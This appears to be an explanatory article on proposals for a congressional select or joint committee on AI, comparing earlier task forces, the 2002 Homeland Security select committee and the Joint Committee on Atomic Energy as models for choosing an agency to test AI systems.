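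In November Senator John Hickenlooper made a select committee on AI an issue in the contest for Democratic leader by writing to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, and withholding his endorsement. Van Hollen backed the idea and said Congress needs "a joint committee," with members from both chambers. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders, who will probably lead the health and labor committee, didn't immediately endorse it. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of Senate Commerce, said taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense."

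Schumer won on December 1 and hasn't taken a public position. His spokeswoman had said beforehand that he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, who have the most to lose from a new panel.

### What a select or joint committee could decide

Earlier panels produced reports but few laws, so some skepticism about another is fair. The 2024 House task force had 24 members and instructions to develop policy "in consultation with committees of jurisdiction," according to FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*. The Senate AI Working Group urged appropriators to write emergency funding language with the committees of jurisdiction. Neither group could send a bill to the floor. In December 2025, House Democrats tried to reduce conflict with the committees by making Lofgren and Frank Pallone co-chairs of their new AI commission because they were the top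 Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce, according to Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). That gives the two committees less reason to fight the commission, but it also makes the commission less likely to propose a testing agency that either committee dislikes.

A select committee without power over bills could still help Congress choose an agency. House Science mostly hears from NIST, Armed Services from NNSA, and the intelligence committees from the NSA. A single panel could question all three agencies together about the same model, in closed session where necessary. It could find out whether the NSA has enough people who can evaluate AI, how quickly NNSA could finish testing a model for nuclear risks, and what CAISI concluded about Fable in June. Then it could recommend an agency and publish its reasons. But any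 bill that followed would still go to the standing committees, and the appropriators would still decide the funding.

A chamber can give a select committee more power. In 2002 the House created one with nine members, led by the majority leader, to write the law establishing the Department of Homeland Security. Twelve standing committees sent it their recommendations, the select committee decided which to accept, and the House passed the bill about a month after its introduction. The select committee settled which offices belonged in which department, the same kind of question that AI testing raises. It had the president's support, and the country had been attacked nine months earlier. Putting the offices in one department didn't simplify congressional oversight. Two years later the 9/11 Commission noted that the department's leaders were answering to 88 committees and subcommittees.

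Joint committees today mostly study and advise. The main past exception was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which from 1946 handled all legislation on the subject for both chambers. It could settle disputes that would now involve half a dozen committees. It also came to champion nuclear power, and had few rivals in Congress until Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint AI committee with similar powers could quickly choose an agency to test models, but a company or agency that won over the committee's leaders would have little need to persuade anyone else.

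Van Hollen's brief endorsement did not specify which kind of committee he meant. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) supports a joint committee because of the danger from AI systems that do AI research. The House can decide whether to create its own panel in the rules it adopts in January, after members have bargained informally over select committees and assignments, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). A joint committee would also need the Senate's agreement.
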